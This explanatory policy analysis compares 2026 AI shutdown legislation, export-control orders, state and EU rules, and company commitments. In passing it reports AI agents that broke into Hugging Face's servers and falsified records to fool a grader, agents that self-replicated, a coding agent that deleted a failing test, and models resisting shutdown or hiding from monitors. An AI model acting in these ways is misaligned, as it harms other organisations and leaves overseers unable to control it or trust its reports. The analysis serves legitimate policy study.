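Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23. The bill defines an AI system as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At Nebius' November price, $100 million would rent 10,000 B300 chips for about 44 days. A company is a "covered entity" if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

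If the revenue test requires one particular model to have earned the $500 million, the bill would not have applied to Fable 5 when Commerce acted, because Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and so earned nothing in 2025. The bill would also exclude almost every new model in its first months. The sponsors presumably meant revenue from all of a company's covered models. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could settle the point, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that.

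The bill would require a covered company to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It doesn't define "shut down" or explain how that differs from stopping inference. The term almost certainly doesn't mean deletion, because a company under an emergency order would have to preserve the weights and operating records.

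DHS would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

DHS could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. The other kinds require no damage. They occur when a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or causes a "loss-of-control scenario" by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples of such a scenario include a model changing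 its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

This threshold is low if read literally. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make a program look fixed is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so DHS could not easily justify a full halt over a deleted test. DHS would still have to decide what a model's goal was, and researchers have no established method for doing that.

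A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, warn users where it could, and confirm to DHS that it had done so. DHS would then check compliance by audit, remote data or inspection, and report to Congress. An inspection could find running instances that the company had missed, like the checkpoint OpenAI overlooked in July.

The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and if DHS did not answer, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

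Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations a fine of up to $2 million. The larger fine is about 11 per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter. If a single model brought in more than $20 million a day, paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. But DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

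### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill may not address the problems caused by that breach or by the hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although Ted Lieu's office says it does in the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).

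Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two obstacles to applying the bill to the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers systems offered to third parties, but most of the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model. It also covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began during a test.

The text leaves room to argue about both. The definition of the company includes the requirement to offer a system to others, but the definition of the technology mentions only the cost of computing. OpenAI would qualify as a covered company because of its commercial models, and DHS might then claim authority over its unreleased models too. The obstacle wouldn't apply to the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because it is a commercial model.

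The bill defines red-teaming as something that takes place "in a controlled environment", and agents running commands on another company's servers had plainly left one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was a single structured test that went wrong. DHS couldn't settle this by rule, because its power to update definitions doesn't extend to covered incidents. Congress could settle it by adding that the testing exception ends when a model reaches a system its testers did not mean it to reach.

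If the bill did apply, the agents' behaviour would probably qualify, since they pursued goals OpenAI had not intended and falsified records to deceive a grader. An order would still have come late, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident and OpenAI had begun stopping the tests before it connected them with Hugging Face.

The June case, which concerned a way around Fable 5's safeguards, fits even less well. Nobody reported that the model had resisted shutdown, hidden anything or caused damage, so DHS would have had no incident to base an order on. In the press release, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe. But credible risk appears in the bill's text only in the description of abilities companies might have to maintain,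 and DHS could issue an order only after an incident.

### The rival bills and their prospects

A US House bill introduced the same day, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would allow earlier action. Sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

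| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland Security | Commerce |
| Models | More than $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 computing operations in training |
| Grounds | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
| Unreleased models | Unclear | Covered |
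| Duration | No limit stated | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Reasons | Report to Congress | Written findings, published with redactions for final orders |
| Appeal to the department | Within 48 hours, answer within 5 days | Within 10 days, answer within 30 days |

The FRONTIER Act would clearly cover a model like OpenAI's research model, but Commerce would have to show a much larger danger than the breach caused. An order would also cover fine-tuned or quantised versions and later models trained substantially on the original's outputs, so a company couldn't avoid it by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

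The FRONTIER Act protects companies less in one respect. Commerce could issue the initial 45-day order on a preliminary determination, which could leave a company without its main product for six weeks. Courts generally could not review it until a final order replaced it. However, the department would have to show at a hearing that adequate evidence supported the order, and withdraw it once the risk had passed.

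Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, a much shorter proposal, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on September 16 and that Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. ITPro reports that Congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House a week later.

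None of these bills had become law by early December. On November 26, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

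Bills that don't pass by January will have to be reintroduced. Their prospects may then improve, because Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the House. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' Senate majority at 56 to 44, still four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. President Trump could also veto a bill. In September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

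### Export control as a shutdown power

The Commerce Department acted in June through an "is informed" letter, which tells a company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce had fairly regularly used such letters against particular buyers of chips and chip-making equipment in China. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

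The main legal doubt is whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export", but only if the technology is "released". The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 probably isn't a release, because the user receives an answer and never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

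Commerce could reply that a foreign company might distil the model from its answers. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail. Export rules exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable code from it. By the same reasoning, providing a model's answers may not count as a controlled release just because someone could use them to distil the model.

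The letter also seemed badly matched to the rule it cited, which concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China. Commerce did not explain which uses Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would assist, and it applied the restriction to foreigners from all countries. Commerce also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

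Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's case partly plausible. Export law fits model weights best, but users of a hosted model never receive the weights. Controlling their export would mainly affect the owner's foreign employees, including some of the people who might fix the problem. The Commerce Department could also argue that certain outputs, such as working attack code, are controlled technology. To justify a ban on all foreign use, it would then have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block those outputs.

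In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, which also suggests that existing law doesn't clearly cover such access.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, but the government lifted it a week later, so the limits of the government's power may remain undecided. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the order left developers and their customers worried about when the government would intervene next.

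Even if the order was lawful, export control is poorly suited to a model that is out of control, because it restricts who may use the model without shutting it down. A company with better identity checks than Anthropic's could have kept serving Americans. An order like June's would also not apply to a misaligned model run by American staff inside their company's own network.

### Rules that require reports, and rules that can stop a model

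American state laws on frontier AI mostly concern disclosure. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It has no equivalent of the "full shutdown" duty in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. If a developer's framework includes a promise to stop, breaking that promise risks a fine of up to $1 million. But the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons.

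New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. The RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An audit might usefully reveal that a company can't stop its models, but it doesn't stop the models.

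Newsom has since moved back toward the idea he vetoed. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that on September 18 he ordered a panel of experts to consider an emergency stop for advanced models, among other rules. Federal law could limit the effect of the panel's advice. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, but Trahan's later outline would preserve state laws that offer stronger protections.

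Since August 2026, Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission request that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to models on the European market, and the act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on sale. A company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it elsewhere.

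The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Under an accord signed on September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported on December 3. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could check whether a company can halt its models but would have no power to order it to do so.

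Britain has no dedicated law either. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Export Control Act 2002 could cover AI, though it is meant to stop risky technology from leaving the country. One MP has proposed amending a forthcoming law to deal with AI that escapes control. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure and independent checks. Business Quarter reports that he wants these principles settled before any British AI bill.

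Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for stronger powers than most of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These controls would apply before a dangerous model had finished training or started work on its successor, a stage the AI Kill Switch Act barely covers. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company shapes for its own benefit. Large companies could afford such rules more easily than small ones, but a power to block training would mainly affect companies as large as Anthropic.

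### What the companies promise

Company policies are vaguer about stopping than they used to be. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this promise. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told the magazine that stopping while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone. The new version still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, so the company could keep going if they believed it was behind, however great they thought the risk was.

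OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework is stricter on paper, requiring the company to halt development of a model that reaches the "critical" level of a dangerous ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI decides what is adequate, and it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Astra's critical rating in hacking, for example, led to a restricted release.

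Anthropic and OpenAI have also stopped treating self-replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes the changes. Anthropic's first policy listed autonomous replication among the abilities that required its ASL-3 protections. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint", which called for further evaluation but did not automatically require those protections, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from a category that can delay a release to one that it only researches.

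OpenAI explained that it tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It said the research categories could cause severe harm but didn't yet meet all of these conditions. That was easier to defend in 2025, before Palisade's agents copied a model across four machines. Anthropic's change has probably mattered less in practice so far, because the company adopted ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 anyway, out of concern about weapons. Still, neither company now promises to hold back a model simply because it can copy itself.

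### Who should hold the switch?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would stop and when it would be justified. The proposals do name someone, but some choose the developer and others a government department, and each choice has an obvious weakness.

The developer knows the most about its model but also has the most to lose by stopping it. Kennedy's bill allows this conflict of interest. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides, but would depend heavily on the company's reports and wouldn't need an outside technical assessment. The FRONTIER Act requires more evidence. If Commerce has published methods for judging the danger, it must apply them before making a final finding. Amodei suggested in a June essay, shortly before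 Commerce's letter arrived, that the government base its decision on a third party's assessment and add protections against political favouritism.

That concern has some basis, since the government had been fighting Anthropic over military uses of Claude for months before the June order. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether officials now have a kill switch for any American AI company whenever someone reports a vulnerability. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer, also of R Street, says the bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a real emergency. He thinks any government switch for communications technology threatens free speech. A similar proposal for the internet failed in 2010, partly because of that fear.

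Lieu's office answers that the government needs clear authority and a clear process. His bill would improve on what happened in June, when the government sent a confidential letter with no deadline and no published reasons. An order under the bill would come with a report to Congress and a defined route to the courts. But the bill wouldn't repeal the export powers, so an administration that found the new process inconvenient could still send another letter.

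Thierer also objects that a legal minimum creates "a false baseline of safety", since companies may meet it and stop competing to do better. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues instead that being able to stop their agents will help companies sell, because customers will trust them. Both effects are possible. The bill could reduce the risk of false confidence if it required companies to rehearse a full halt under inspection. As written, it makes DHS's shutdown standards voluntary and requires verification only after an emergency order, so a company might not discover that its switch doesn't work until an emergency.

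### Models beyond the reach of an order

Laws that focus on sales or deployment don't cover models that developers run only internally. The FRONTIER Act is the clearest exception because it explicitly mentions internal use. But the company will usually know about an internal danger first, and officials can act only if they learn of it.

Published weights also complicate the AI Kill Switch Act. If the bill required the ability to stop every copy, nobody it covers could lawfully publish a model's weights. A requirement covering only the developer's own instances would leave other copies running. Unlike S.B. 1047, the bill doesn't limit the duty to models under the developer's control, though it directs DHS to consider how a developer makes its weights available when updating the definitions.

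An American order also usually has no force abroad. Thierer points out that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, and warns that stricter rules could put American companies at a disadvantage. The bill could still affect some foreign models, because a company can be covered without having developed the system it runs. An American cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting a large Chinese model would have to be able to stop it. DHS would have no such power over Moonshot's own servers in China or over a private user who had downloaded the files. Stopping those copies would require cooperation from other governments, or chips that stop working without a licence.
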